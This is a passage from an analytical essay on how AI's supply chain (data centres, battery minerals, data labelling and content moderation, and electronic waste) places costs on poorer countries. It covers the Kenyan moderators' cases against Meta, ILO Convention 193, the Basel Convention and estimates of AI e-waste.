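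Ownership is a less reliable clue to whom a data centre serves. African companies have invested about $8 billion in data centres abroad, all of it in other African countries, which suggests that they are building for African customers. But an American company may build in Johannesburg to serve South Africans, and a South African company could sell its computing to Europe.

Aczel and colleagues call their discussion of these issues "Local Costs, Distant Benefits", a phrase that describes many communities better than it describes countries. They say that countries with large data centres gain jobs, tax revenue and more control over technology, while people living nearby bear the strain on water, land and air. The sharpest conflict over a data centre is therefore often between a town and its national government.

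Host governments could require operators to publish how much of their computing they sell abroad. For the planned centre near Durban, these figures would show whether South Africans were giving up scarce electricity to serve their own hospitals and banks or customers in other countries. Durban could then charge foreign customers enough to pay for new power supplies.

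## Minerals and data work bought from poorer countries

Companies that want lithium or labelled images have to buy them, whereas a town whose river cools a foreign company's servers may receive nothing for the water. The mine gets the market price and the person who labels the images gets a wage, so a defender of this trade can fairly ask what harm the buyers have done to the countries that supply them.

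Part of the cost is still unpaid if the work harms people outside the contract, such as villagers whose stream a mine has polluted. If the company compensated them for the damage, the externality would disappear, even if the miners' wages stayed low.

A worker who signs a contract can still be harmed without compensation if the employer hides the risk. Suppose someone would do ordinary office work for 400 a month but would want 500 to watch violent videos all day. If the employer advertises office work at 400 and then assigns the videos, the worker gets 100 a month less than they would have wanted for that work. Someone who knew about the videos and accepted 400 for lack of other work has a different complaint, about weak bargaining power.

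### From the mine to the server

AI uses cobalt and lithium mainly in batteries. Data centres need batteries to keep running between a power cut and the start of the generators, and the phones and laptops on which people use AI also contain them. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. Most of it goes to refineries in China and then to battery makers, largely in East Asia. Refiners mix ore from many mines, so the owner of a data centre can rarely tell which mines supplied the metal in its batteries.

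Some of the clearest measurements of harm come from Kolwezi, a Congolese mining town. Banza Lubaba Nkulu and colleagues (2018), in *Sustainability of artisanal mining of cobalt in DR Congo*, tested residents of a neighbourhood that diggers had turned into a cobalt mine. The residents had much more cobalt in their blood and urine than people in a nearby area without a mine. The difference was greatest in children, who also showed signs of DNA damage linked to the exposure.

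The children had no part in any sale of cobalt, so their exposure was uncompensated. Some of their parents probably earned money from the digging, but neighbours who did not dig were exposed to the dust and earned nothing from it. The study was small and measured exposure, not later illness. It also covered hand digging in a residential area, which is more dangerous to neighbours than a fenced industrial mine.

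Industrial mines can do damage on a larger scale, though some try to make up for it. The Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine in Madagascar cleared about 2,064 hectares of forest, and its owners paid to protect forest elsewhere. *On track to achieve no net loss of forest at Madagascar's biggest mine* (Devenish et al., 2022) estimates that by January 2020 this had prevented the loss of about 1,644 hectares, or four-fifths of what the mine had destroyed, though the true figure could be between 674 and 5,122 hectares. But protecting a forest usually means stopping villagers from clearing it for crops, so the company can offset its damage to the forest and still leave some of its poorest neighbours with less land to farm.

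### How much of the mining is for AI

Electric cars account for far more of the demand for battery metals than computers do. A car's battery contains several kilograms of lithium, compared with a few grams at most in a phone's. Vehicles use most of the world's lithium and are the largest users of cobalt, followed by phones, laptops and other portable devices. Backup batteries in data centres are a much smaller market.

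AI also needs copper for power cables and gallium for some chips and power equipment. The IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres' yearly demand in 2030 could equal about 2 per cent of current world demand for copper and more than 10 per cent for gallium. These figures cover all data centres, so AI's own share is lower. Nearly all refined gallium comes from China, one of the two leading countries in AI. Gallium, the mineral for which data centres matter most, is therefore a poor example of harm left with a country that does not share AI's benefits.

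One AI service needed as much metal as 5,659 smartphones, according to a comparison Tubaro cites. Almost all of that metal was in web servers and users' own devices rather than in specialised AI hardware. Most users would have bought a phone or laptop anyway, so only a small part of the mining happened because of AI.

Suppose that AI buys 2 per cent of a mine's output. If it stopped buying, the mine would usually do slightly less damage, though other buyers might take some of the ore at a lower price. The damage may not fall in proportion to output. If damage equals the square of output, cutting output from 100 to 98 reduces damage from 10,000 to 9,604, or by about 4 per cent. Villagers near the mine would hardly notice even that reduction.

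Such a small share is strong evidence against the claim that AI is driving the mining boom, and a campaign to protect Kolwezi would do better to start with carmakers. It is a weaker defence against the claim that AI companies owe something for the damage, because a company that buys 2 per cent of the ore has no less reason to pay for its part of the harm than one that buys 40 per cent. If every small buyer could excuse itself, nobody would be responsible for the damage from a mine with 50 equal customers.

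AI's indirect demand for minerals may grow as technology companies buy cleaner power. Tubaro cites an IEA estimate that an offshore wind farm needs nine times as much mineral material as a gas-fired power station of the same capacity. Replacing gas with wind cuts carbon emissions and air pollution near the data centre, but it adds to demand for mining, some of it in poorer countries. According to the same IEA work, world demand for minerals could double by 2040 under existing policies and quadruple with faster decarbonisation. Most of that growth would come from the change in energy supply, with or without AI.

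### What data workers do

Data work depends much more directly on AI. Tubaro divides it into three kinds of task. In preparation, workers make the examples a model learns from, for instance by recording their voices or noting whether a speaker sounds angry. In verification, they check a model's output, and may try to provoke harmful answers so that engineers can prevent them. In impersonation, they step in for an AI system when it cannot handle a case, sometimes without the customer knowing.

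Moderators who remove violent or abusive posts from social media now do similar work. Software finds many of these posts, and the moderators' decisions help train it and correct its mistakes. A moderator in Nairobi may therefore be both protecting Facebook's users and improving its AI.

An AI company rarely employs these people. It may hire an outsourcing company, which employs staff in an office, or use an online platform, which offers tasks to people at home and treats them as self-employed. Either can pass the work on to others. Tubaro describes workers in Madagascar who get tasks and hand them out to relatives and friends. The people who end up doing the work may never learn who the customer is.

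### Pay and hidden hours

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, ran the largest early survey of online task workers, covering 3,500 people in 75 countries (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, 2018). In 2017 they earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work. For every paid hour, they spent about 20 minutes on unpaid work such as looking for tasks, which reduced their average earnings to about $3.30 an hour. Workers in Africa averaged $1.33.

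The survey is old for a fast-changing industry, and it covered people on public platforms rather than employees of outsourcing companies. But it shows why an advertised rate can mislead. Someone could reasonably choose an offer of $4.43 an hour over a local job paying $4, then find that the local job paid better.

The Facebook moderators in Nairobi earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That was good pay for unskilled work in Kenya, about four times Nairobi's minimum wage for a general labourer. But many of the moderators had moved from other African countries for the job and knew languages that Facebook needed.

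### Trauma at work and at home

More than 140 of these moderators were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Their lawyers filed the diagnoses as evidence against Meta, Facebook's owner, and its contractor Sama. At least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. Four developed a fear of patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies.

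These moderators were suing the companies, so they are unlikely to be typical, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have been ill without the job. We therefore can't use the diagnoses to estimate what share of all moderators the work harms, but they are serious evidence that it harmed many of these people, since the symptoms closely match what they had to watch.

Some of the harm clearly fell on people who were not party to the contract, since moderators reported broken marriages and lost contact with their families. Whether the moderators themselves had agreed to the harm depends on what they knew. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya* records a claim in the Kenyan litigation that the job advertisements did not warn applicants what the work involved. If that is true, applicants did not accept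 the wage as payment for a risk they understood.

Moderators who moved to another country for the job may lose the right to stay there if they resign. In their case, it is harder to defend the companies by arguing that any moderator knew what the job involved after a week and was free to leave. Moderators may also realise that a video is disturbing without knowing how watching hundreds of them will affect their health.

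Better terms were evidently possible. Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the moderators want mental-health support like the support Facebook offers in other countries. If Meta could afford to provide it there, cost is a poor explanation for withholding it in Nairobi.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His claims included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental-health support and action against a union. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that the court had no jurisdiction over it. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because the company sold advertising and offered its services in Kenya.

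By then Meta had decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it, and more than 200 people lost their jobs as a result. In March 2023 a group of moderators brought a second case, and 183 eventually joined it. They said that the dismissals were unfair and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama workers. A judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work on Facebook's software.

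The ruling matters beyond Kenya because outsourcing normally lets a company buy work without taking on an employer's duties. If the company that controls the work counts as the employer, workers can sue the party that can afford proper care. A contractor with one large customer may have neither the money nor the freedom to change how the work is done.

In June 2023 the court ordered psychiatric care for the moderators and told Sama to keep paying them while the case continued. The two sides then tried mediation, which failed that October. According to DW's *Kenya* (2023), the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies were stalling. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt for the moderators' unpaid wages, because the company had not deliberately defied the order.

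Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024, so both cases could go ahead in Kenya. But in February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*). The dispute was still going on that November, when the Oversight Lab, a campaign group, called for compensation and stricter rules for outsourcing companies (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

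A newer case is more closely connected to AI. Muthoni (2026) reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that the moderators' work included training Meta's AI on images recorded by its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They are claiming an average of 120 million shillings each, equal to 2,000 months of the earlier moderators' pay, though a court may award much less or nothing.

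These cases are the best evidence so far that a host country's courts can hear claims against a foreign technology company, but the process can be slow. More than four years after Motaung sued, the main rulings in his favour concerned where he could bring his claim, and the courts had not yet decided on compensation.

The host government may have mixed feelings about such cases. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took the problem to Kenya's president when the moderators sued. It also found at least 12 publicly documented arrangements between Kenya and large technology companies since 2023, many with terms hidden from the public. A government that wants outsourcing jobs has a reason to protect the companies that bring them, even while its judges hear claims against those companies.

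### Argentina's lithium and its dollar earners

Argentina sells both lithium and data work to the United States. It has about a fifth of the world's known lithium resources and is the fourth-largest producer. Tubaro describes rules that welcome foreign investors and make exporting easy, but years of economic instability have discouraged those investors from building plants to process the lithium further. The country therefore earns little from the later, better-paid stages of battery making. It also earns less when lithium prices fall, as they did after a peak in 2022.

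Mining has brought Argentina infrastructure and foreign currency, but also disputes over pollution and how to divide the revenue. Tubaro cites a count of 28 mining conflicts there in 2022, fewer than in Chile or Mexico and more than in Brazil. The count covers mining in general, and it reflects people's objections to mines rather than measured effects on their water.

Argentina's data workers are often fairly well off. Many are men in their twenties and thirties who have been to university and have another job. In their spare time, they do tasks for mostly American clients to earn dollars, which hold their value better than the peso. Turning the dollars into pesos at a good rate can require virtual wallets, cryptocurrency and black-market dealers, so the work mainly suits people who know how to use them.

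Writing about Argentina, Tubaro complains of free-riding on local employers, but the size of this cost is doubtful. An employer that pays for a worker's health insurance would pay the same if the worker did no data work in the evening. It loses something only if the extra work makes its employee tired or ill. Tubaro also worries that dollars exchanged informally escape tax. This reduces tax revenue if the data work replaces taxed work, but revenue may stay about the same if people do it on top of their usual jobs.

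Argentina's data workers are therefore a weak example of exported harm. Data tasks may pay poorly compared with a good local job, but these workers already have such a job, and many choose to keep doing the tasks for a long time.

### Madagascar's nickel and its graduates

Madagascar is much poorer, and its data workers have fewer alternatives. Its largest mining project, Ambatovy, belongs to a Japanese and a South Korean company and is the biggest foreign investment the country has ever received. In 2023 Japan, South Korea and other East Asian countries bought about two-thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports.

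The revenue figures support the complaint that the country gains too little. In 2021 mining produced 32.2 per cent of Madagascar's exports and 4.8 per cent of its national income, but only 1.07 per cent of government revenue. Per unit of income, mining generated less than a quarter as much government revenue as the economy as a whole. The mining code offers foreign investors favourable tax treatment, which may explain part of the gap. A government could defend low taxes as necessary to attract a mine that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, though the ore would have stayed in the country.

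Mining also creates few jobs in Madagascar, and mining companies buy little from local businesses. According to research that Tubaro cites, almost half of the population does not know how rich in minerals the country is. People who do not know this are unlikely to demand a larger share of the wealth. Madagascar has joined an international scheme for publishing mining contracts and payments, but progress has been slow. Transparency International's Madagascan branch has reported harm to communities near Ambatovy.

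This mine's link to AI is weak. Most of the world's nickel goes into stainless steel, and Tubaro infers the connection from the fact that Japan and South Korea make electronic components. No one has traced Ambatovy's nickel to a server. The mine may have harmed its neighbours, but AI has probably had little to do with that.

Most of Madagascar's data work goes to France, often to start-ups that build AI products. Home internet is very expensive on the island, so small local companies provide offices and computers and pay their workers salaries. Nine in ten of the workers are under 35, three-quarters have been through higher education and more than two-thirds are men. For many, it is their first job after university.

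These jobs are often temporary, and part of the pay can depend on performance targets. Pay is low compared with the cost of living in the capital, Antananarivo, so many younger workers live with their parents, and those with children struggle. Promotion is difficult because French clients either manage the work themselves or give the middle-management posts to more experienced contractors in North Africa.

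Tubaro's two case studies draw on existing research, official statistics and years of familiarity with the industry. The article does not measure damage to water, health or family budgets, and Tubaro acknowledges that such case studies cannot test whether AI caused what they describe. They are most useful for showing how differently the same trade can affect people. A graduate in Antananarivo with no other job offer is much less able to refuse the work than an Argentine accountant who labels images for extra dollars and can stop when the pay gets worse.

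### Who gains from the trade

For some people, data work is clearly better than what they would otherwise have. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* by assigning applicants to groups at random. The people who received training and a job referral later had lower unemployment and higher earnings than the comparison group. This is much better evidence than a comparison of wage rates, because it shows what happened to similar people who did not get the same chance. It is not evidence about trauma, however, and a moderator's health could suffer even if she earned more.

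Sama's workers also have a lot to lose if the foreign customer leaves. In April 2026 the company announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The harm these cuts did to workers suggests that outsourcing is not purely exploitation. But the cuts also show how little power a contractor has. Sama tried to keep the work and failed, and a company in that position can hardly insist on a higher price to pay for counselling.

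| Benefit | People who are likely to receive it | People who may miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay than other local work | Kenyans without a steady job; Argentines who want dollars | Madagascan graduates who cannot live on the wage |
| A start in technology work | Trainees who can move on to other employers | Workers whose clients keep the senior jobs abroad |
| Mineral revenue | Mine owners, and governments that tax well | Villages near the mine, if the money stays in the capital |

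The table also suggests why arguments about the trade often go unresolved. One side describes the trainee who found a better job, the other the villager who lost a stream. Both people can live in the same country, and the trainee's gain does not help the villager.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The ILO's member states adopted Convention No. 193, the first treaty on platform work, in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Argentina abstained. The treaty covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, as well as taxi rides and deliveries, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

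The convention applies to both employees and self-employed people. Governments that ratify it must ensure that a worker's status depends mainly on the facts of the job, even if the contract says otherwise. They must also protect all platform workers' health and safety, and their right to form unions and bargain collectively. Employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage. For the self-employed, governments only have to consider whether a minimum should apply, so many people who do tasks at home could still earn very little.

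The convention's rule on dangerous work could help content moderators. It protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as protecting an online worker who stops viewing harmful content. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, interprets the text generously. An employer could argue that one more violent video is not an imminent danger, since the harm builds up over months.

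It is also uncertain whether the convention would cover a company like Sama. To count as a "digital labour platform", a company must use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. The convention also covers intermediaries, including firms in a subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker. If Meta's software automatically assigned posts to moderators in Nairobi, the moderators' lawyers could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama the intermediary. Meta could reply that it was only Sama's customer. National laws and courts will have to settle the question.

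The convention binds only countries that ratify it. Each must apply it to platforms and intermediaries operating in its territory and to people working there, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains. Negotiators also planned detailed, non-binding recommendations but ran out of time to finish them.

How much the convention would help a graduate in Antananarivo would depend largely on whether Madagascar ratified and enforced it. If it did, she could rely on the convention against a local company that met the definition. If only France ratified and enforced it, she might have a claim involving a platform that operates in France, but a French start-up that only bought finished data from a Madagascan company could fall outside the convention.

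## Electronic waste and the treaty meant to control it

The owner of a worn-out server can repair it, recycle it or pay somebody to take it away, and whoever charges least may be in another country. By the 1980s companies in rich countries were dumping much of their toxic waste in Africa, and cases such as the Italian shipment of chemical waste to Koko, Nigeria, caused a public outcry. Governments responded in 1989 by adopting the Basel Convention to control waste exports. It took effect in 1992, and almost every country has since joined, but the United States has not.

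Waste is an unusual subject for a treaty, because lead that leaks from a dump usually poisons people nearby, not people in another country. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort?*, point out that if every country regulated its own dumps well, trade in waste would be as beneficial as any other trade. They see the convention as a second-best policy for countries that cannot regulate their dumps well and are better off limiting their waste imports. But the convention relies largely on their governments to refuse dangerous shipments, and a government that cannot supervise a dump may not be good at judging which shipments to accept.

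### The waste dumped in Abidjan

On 19 August 2006 the Probo Koala, a cargo ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura, docked at Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire with 528 cubic metres of highly toxic waste. The authorities knew the ship carried chemical waste and let it unload on condition that Trafigura found a company to treat the cargo, but they did not check whether the company, Tommy, had the skills or equipment. The waste ended up at several sites around the city, none of which could treat it. Seventeen people died and more than 100,000 suffered some contamination.

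In February 2007 Trafigura's subsidiaries agreed to pay the government 95 billion CFA francs (about €145 million), with 22 billion for the clean-up and 73 billion for damage to the state and the victims. In return the government gave up all present and future claims, and three Trafigura executives left prison the next day. If the state had kept none of the 73 billion, 100,000 victims would have received about €1,100 each. The government later produced no evidence that the money had reached them.

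Victims who sued got little. More than 16,000 people joined the largest claim, but in 2012 the Supreme Court awarded damages of 50 million francs (about €76,000) to the families of only seven people who had died. The courts dismissed other claims because the victims could not prove that the waste had caused their losses. A criminal court jailed Tommy's chief executive for 20 years and an employee of another local company for five, but acquitted the officials.

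Three human-rights groups then took the state to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and Others v. Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), the court found that the state had violated the rights to life and to an effective remedy. Allowing the waste to be unloaded itself breached the Bamako Convention, an African treaty that prohibits imports of hazardous waste. The court acknowledged that the harm originated with Trafigura, but held the state mainly responsible. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya* (2023) argued that the state's liability was not well established.

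The ruling gives governments a reason to inspect future ships. *The responsibility of states for environmental damage caused by multinational corporations* (Mpunga-Biayi, 2025) concludes from the ruling that states must take steps to prevent such damage. But the ruling also leaves the country that received the waste responsible for most of the remedy, while the settlement protected the company from that country's government.

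### From notice to take-back

Under the Basel Convention, waste is hazardous if it belongs to a listed category, such as waste containing lead, mercury or cadmium, and has a dangerous property, such as being toxic, flammable or corrosive. A country can also define other waste as hazardous in its own law.

If a recycler in Malaysia wants to send old circuit boards containing lead to a smelter in Japan, Malaysia must first give written notice to Japan and any country the boards will pass through. Under this procedure, called prior informed consent, the boards cannot leave until Japan has agreed in writing. A document must then accompany them to the smelter.

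A country can also refuse in advance by banning imports, and other members must then stop their exporters from sending the waste there. Members may not trade such waste with non-members without a separate agreement.

A shipment without notice or consent is illegal. If the exporter is to blame, the exporting state has 30 days from learning of the problem to ensure that the exporter takes the waste back, or to take it back itself. If that is impracticable, it must arrange for proper disposal elsewhere. If the importer is to blame, the importing state must dispose of the waste safely. Returning the waste shifts the cost of disposal back to the country that exported it, but does not compensate people who have already breathed fumes from the waste.

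Critics complained that the consent procedure made the toxic trade respectable. In 1995 the treaty's members therefore adopted the Ban Amendment, which prohibits the European Union, members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to all other countries. It did not take effect until December 2019, and it binds only the treaty members that have accepted it.

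Until 1 January 2025, the Basel Convention allowed exporters to send some electronic waste abroad without consent, on the presumption that it was harmless. Under the convention's *E-waste Amendments*, all electronic waste exports now need consent, but the ban still covers only hazardous electronic waste. The treaty's minimum rules for members that have accepted both amendments are as follows.

| Retired equipment | Between two richer members | From a richer to a poorer member |
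|---|---|---|
| Hazardous electronic waste | Allowed with written consent | Prohibited |
| Other electronic waste | Allowed with written consent | Allowed with written consent |
| Working equipment for reuse | Usually outside the treaty | Usually outside the treaty |

### Second-hand labels and the United States

Exporters have an incentive to describe their cargo as working equipment. Members also disagree about whether broken equipment sent for repair counts as waste. A dealer can therefore label dead computers "for repair" and may go undetected if nobody tests them. If the exporting or importing country classifies equipment sent for repair as waste and has told the other members, both countries must follow the consent procedure. Members agreed in 2025 to revise the convention's list of disposal operations, which helps determine what counts as waste, but the changes will take effect only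 in 2030, according to the Basel Convention's *Text of the Convention*.

A stricter definition would restrict second-hand exports, many of which are useful. A school that cannot afford new computers may get several more years out of old ones. But the computers will eventually become waste in the school's country, and the treaty does not require the original exporter to take them back.

Another gap is that the treaty does not oblige the American government to stop or take back a shipment of controlled waste, even though a member that accepts the shipment without a separate agreement with the United States breaks the treaty. The Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* warned that the new rules would significantly restrict the markets open to American exporters. How much they restrict those markets depends on customs officers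 in the importing countries.

The Basel Action Network, a campaign group separate from the treaty's secretariat, has tried to trace this trade with customs data, field visits and GPS trackers. In *Following the Smoke* (2025), it accuses ten American brokers of sending large amounts of electronic waste to countries that prohibit it. According to Resource Recycling, the group counted more than 10,000 containers between January 2023 and February 2025, holding about 169,000 tonnes worth over $1 billion. That is roughly $6,000 a tonne, so some of the cargo may have been valuable parts or working machines. Customs data cannot show how much of it was waste, and trackers show only where particular devices went.

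Most of the containers went to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reports that many Chinese recycling businesses moved to Southeast Asia after China banned foreign waste in 2017. In April 2026 Malaysia began enforcing a complete ban on electronic waste imports, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysia tightens fight against toxic trade with e-waste ban*. The trade may move again. Eco-Business' *Bangladesh's e-waste burden grows as illegal imports surge* reports that Bangladesh has become a net importer of electronic waste, even though it belongs to the convention and has its own rules on such waste.

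The ITU (2024), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 5.1 million tonnes of electronic waste crossed a border in 2022, of which about 3.3 million went from rich countries to middle- and low-income ones without controls or documents. Informal workshops handled most of the roughly 18 million tonnes of electronic waste in the poorer half of the world's countries. Even if all 3.3 million tonnes had gone to those countries, most of what the workshops handled would have come from local consumers, so many workers would still burn cables and breathe the smoke if the imports stopped.

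### Whether the treaty reduced shipments

The convention looks successful in simple comparisons. Kellenberg and Levinson studied trade among 124 countries from 1988 to 2008 in 60 customs categories of waste, scrap, slag, residue and ash. After they accounted for the size of the trading partners' economies, the distance between them and similar factors, shipments were about 33 per cent smaller when the exporting country had joined the convention.

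But countries whose waste exports were growing slowly may have been more willing to join. The researchers therefore compared the waste trade between each pair of countries before and after one of them joined, and allowed for anything that changed a country's total waste trade in a given year. The apparent effect then disappeared. Average yearly shipments from richer countries that accepted the ban on exports to poorer ones show why.

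| Destination | Before the exporter accepted the ban | Afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other richer countries | about 88,000 tons | about 105,000 tons | 17,051 tons |
| Poorer countries | about 17,000 tons | about 34,000 tons | 17,290 tons |

Shipments to poorer countries doubled. If the ban had worked, they should have grown more slowly than shipments to richer countries. The researchers also found no signs that exporters were evading it by sending waste through richer countries that had not accepted the ban.

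The one exception they found was in the 20 most clearly hazardous categories, where shipments from richer to poorer countries were 44 per cent lower once the *importing* country had accepted the ban. Kellenberg and Levinson see this as a country protecting itself, which it could have done without a treaty. The drop still suggests that a complete ban may be easier for a weak government to enforce than a permit system. A customs officer who finds old circuit boards in a container can turn it away without judging whether the recycler is competent.

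The finding that the treaty did almost nothing rests on customs categories, which are only a rough guide to hazardous waste. A crushed car, for example, counts as scrap whether or not anyone drained its oil. Trade in these categories correlates only moderately with the shipments that members reported under the convention, but those reports would not have allowed a comparison with the years before members joined. Smuggled waste does not appear under the right category. Electronic waste did not have its own customs code until 2022, so the study provides little evidence about old computers.

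The study ended 11 years before the ban formally took effect, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because Kellenberg and Levinson report that most countries that had accepted the ban had already written it into their own law. A more serious problem is that they left out any pair of countries in years when that pair traded no waste. If the treaty ended a trade completely, the data would not include that success. The main estimate for exporters that accepted the ban was a fall of about 15 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, though this does not prove that the effect was zero.

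A later study, *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements* (Deltas and Thakur, 2023), includes the missing zeros and presents early results from data running to 2019. Deltas and Thakur argue that the effect of joining depends on how many countries are already members, because members may trade hazardous waste freely only with each other. They estimate that when half the world has joined, a new member's waste trade falls by 62 per cent with non-members and 23 per cent with members. When 90 per cent has joined, its trade with non-members falls by 52 per cent, but its trade with members nearly triples.

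An average over the whole period would hide these opposite effects. The convention may therefore have changed who trades waste with whom without reducing the total. That could still be an improvement if members send waste to better recyclers, but neither study measured pollution where the waste arrived. Deltas and Thakur's estimates also cover the value of all waste trade, so they do not show what happened to exports from rich countries to poor ones.

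### How much waste AI hardware may produce

In the best-known estimate, generative AI could create 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. This figure is a projection, because most of the servers had not been built when researchers made it. *E-waste Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the estimate by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, explains the method, which starts with a forecast of demand for computing.

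To answer a question, a model does about two calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers assumed a model with 100 billion parameters and a user who uses 10,000 tokens a day. That user needs 2 quadrillion calculations a day, which take about nine seconds on one of the processors in the study, so one processor could serve nearly 10,000 such users. The researchers added the computing needed for training, forecast the number of users from the growth of services such as Facebook and TikTok, and calculated how many servers would be needed. They assumed that operators would discard every server after three years, and multiplied the number discarded by the weight of a server.

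The published version varied the rate of growth. According to *Garbage Out*, a summary of the study, the slowest scenario had hardware production growing by 41 per cent a year and the fastest had demand for computing growing by 136 per cent. Total waste by 2030 ranged from 1.2 to 5 million tonnes. The yearly figure of 2.5 million must come from one of the faster scenarios, since it is twice the slowest scenario's total for the whole period. The IET, an engineering institution, puts the study's starting point at 2,600 tonnes in 2023.

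The high figure of 2.5 million tonnes is hard to reconcile with forecasts of electricity use. The study's early version lists the weight of an eight-processor server as 0.13 kg, evidently a slip for 0.13 tonnes. At that weight, 2.5 million tonnes is about 19 million servers, or nearly 10 million if racks and cables made up half the weight. Even 10 million servers would use about 1,500 TWh a year at the power use Syed and colleagues assumed for their hypothetical projects, while the IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Unless the published study assumed much heavier or more efficient equipment, its fastest scenario looks too high.

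Basel Action Network's *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes a year by 2030. The figure includes cooling, batteries and power equipment, as well as phones and computers that people might replace early because of AI. The group says that servers and their racks make up only 13 per cent of a data centre's equipment by weight, so the wider scope is reasonable for the data centres themselves. Including early replacement of phones is much more speculative. The "40 to 60 times" in the title implies a baseline of about 0.2 million tonnes a year. Compared with 2.5 million tonnes, the new estimate is only three to five times as high.

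| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 62 million tonnes in 2022 | All electronic waste | United Nations estimate |
| 82 million tonnes in 2030 | All electronic waste | United Nations projection |
| 2.5 million tonnes in 2030 | Generative AI servers | Model of future demand for computing |
| 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes in 2030 | Data-centre equipment and devices replaced because of AI | Model of planned construction |
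| 169,000 tonnes in about two years | Electronics of all kinds shipped by ten American brokers | Campaign group's analysis of trade data |

Even if AI servers produced 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2030, they would account for about 3 per cent of the total, based on figures in the Global E-waste Monitor (2024). Most electronic waste would still be old phones, fridges and televisions.

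The same study's best-known remedy is to use servers for one more year, which it found would avoid 62 per cent of the waste. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which tests software for sorting old data-centre parts, repeats this finding, but much of the saving is a delay. Suppose an operator buys 100 servers in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027. If each lasts three years, the operator will have discarded all 700 by the end of 2030. If each lasts four years, it will have discarded only 300 by then, a reduction of 57 per cent, but it will discard the other 400 in 2031. In the early version of the study, the extra year came from moving old AI servers to lighter tasks. This would save some waste permanently if operators bought fewer ordinary servers as a result.

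### Where retired servers go

No public data track AI servers from the data centre to the place where they are dismantled. Wang and colleagues divided the waste among regions by counting where the developers of 56 AI models were based. If an American company retired a server in Ireland, their method would assign it to North America, and it cannot show whether a dealer later sent the server to Malaysia.

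Large operators reuse a lot of equipment. Wang and colleagues report that Google resold 4.9 million components in 2021, and that Microsoft aimed to reuse or recycle 90 per cent of its cloud hardware by 2025. Such figures usually don't track what happens to equipment after the first buyer. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) left any benefit from recycling out of its main results, because the amount depends on each product's second life and final treatment.

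Schön and colleagues cite a European waste company that reuses or recycles 81 per cent of the weight of the servers it collects. That share probably includes more of the steel and aluminium than of the scarcer metals, which are harder to remove. Some operators shred working equipment to protect the data on it. Shredding prevents reuse, but it also makes it less likely that broken servers will be exported as second-hand ones.

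The United States is outside the treaty and has the largest share of the world's data centres, so much of the AI hardware will be retired there, and it is reasonable to worry about exports to poorer countries. The evidence that such exports are already happening covers American electronics in general rather than AI servers in particular. American operators could partly settle whether AI servers are also exported by publishing where their servers end up.

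### Consent for data centres and data work

Prior informed consent suits a container of old servers because somebody knows what is in it and who sent it, the importing country can refuse it before any harm occurs, and the exporter can take it back. Carbon dioxide has none of these features, and no country can refuse its share of the warming.

A data centre is closer to the container of waste, because it cannot operate without the host government's permission. But information about the project is often missing. A rule modelled on the Basel procedure could require the company to give figures for water, electricity, generator use and foreign sales before it receives a permit. The people of Cerrillos or Querétaro could then debate those figures while the project could still change.

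A host country can demand all this without a treaty, but a treaty would make it harder for companies to pit host countries against each other. The first members might lose projects to countries that stayed out, much as the early members that Deltas and Thakur describe lost trade, and the rule would work better as more countries joined. Even with wide membership, a government could agree to something that harmed its own people, as happened in Abidjan.

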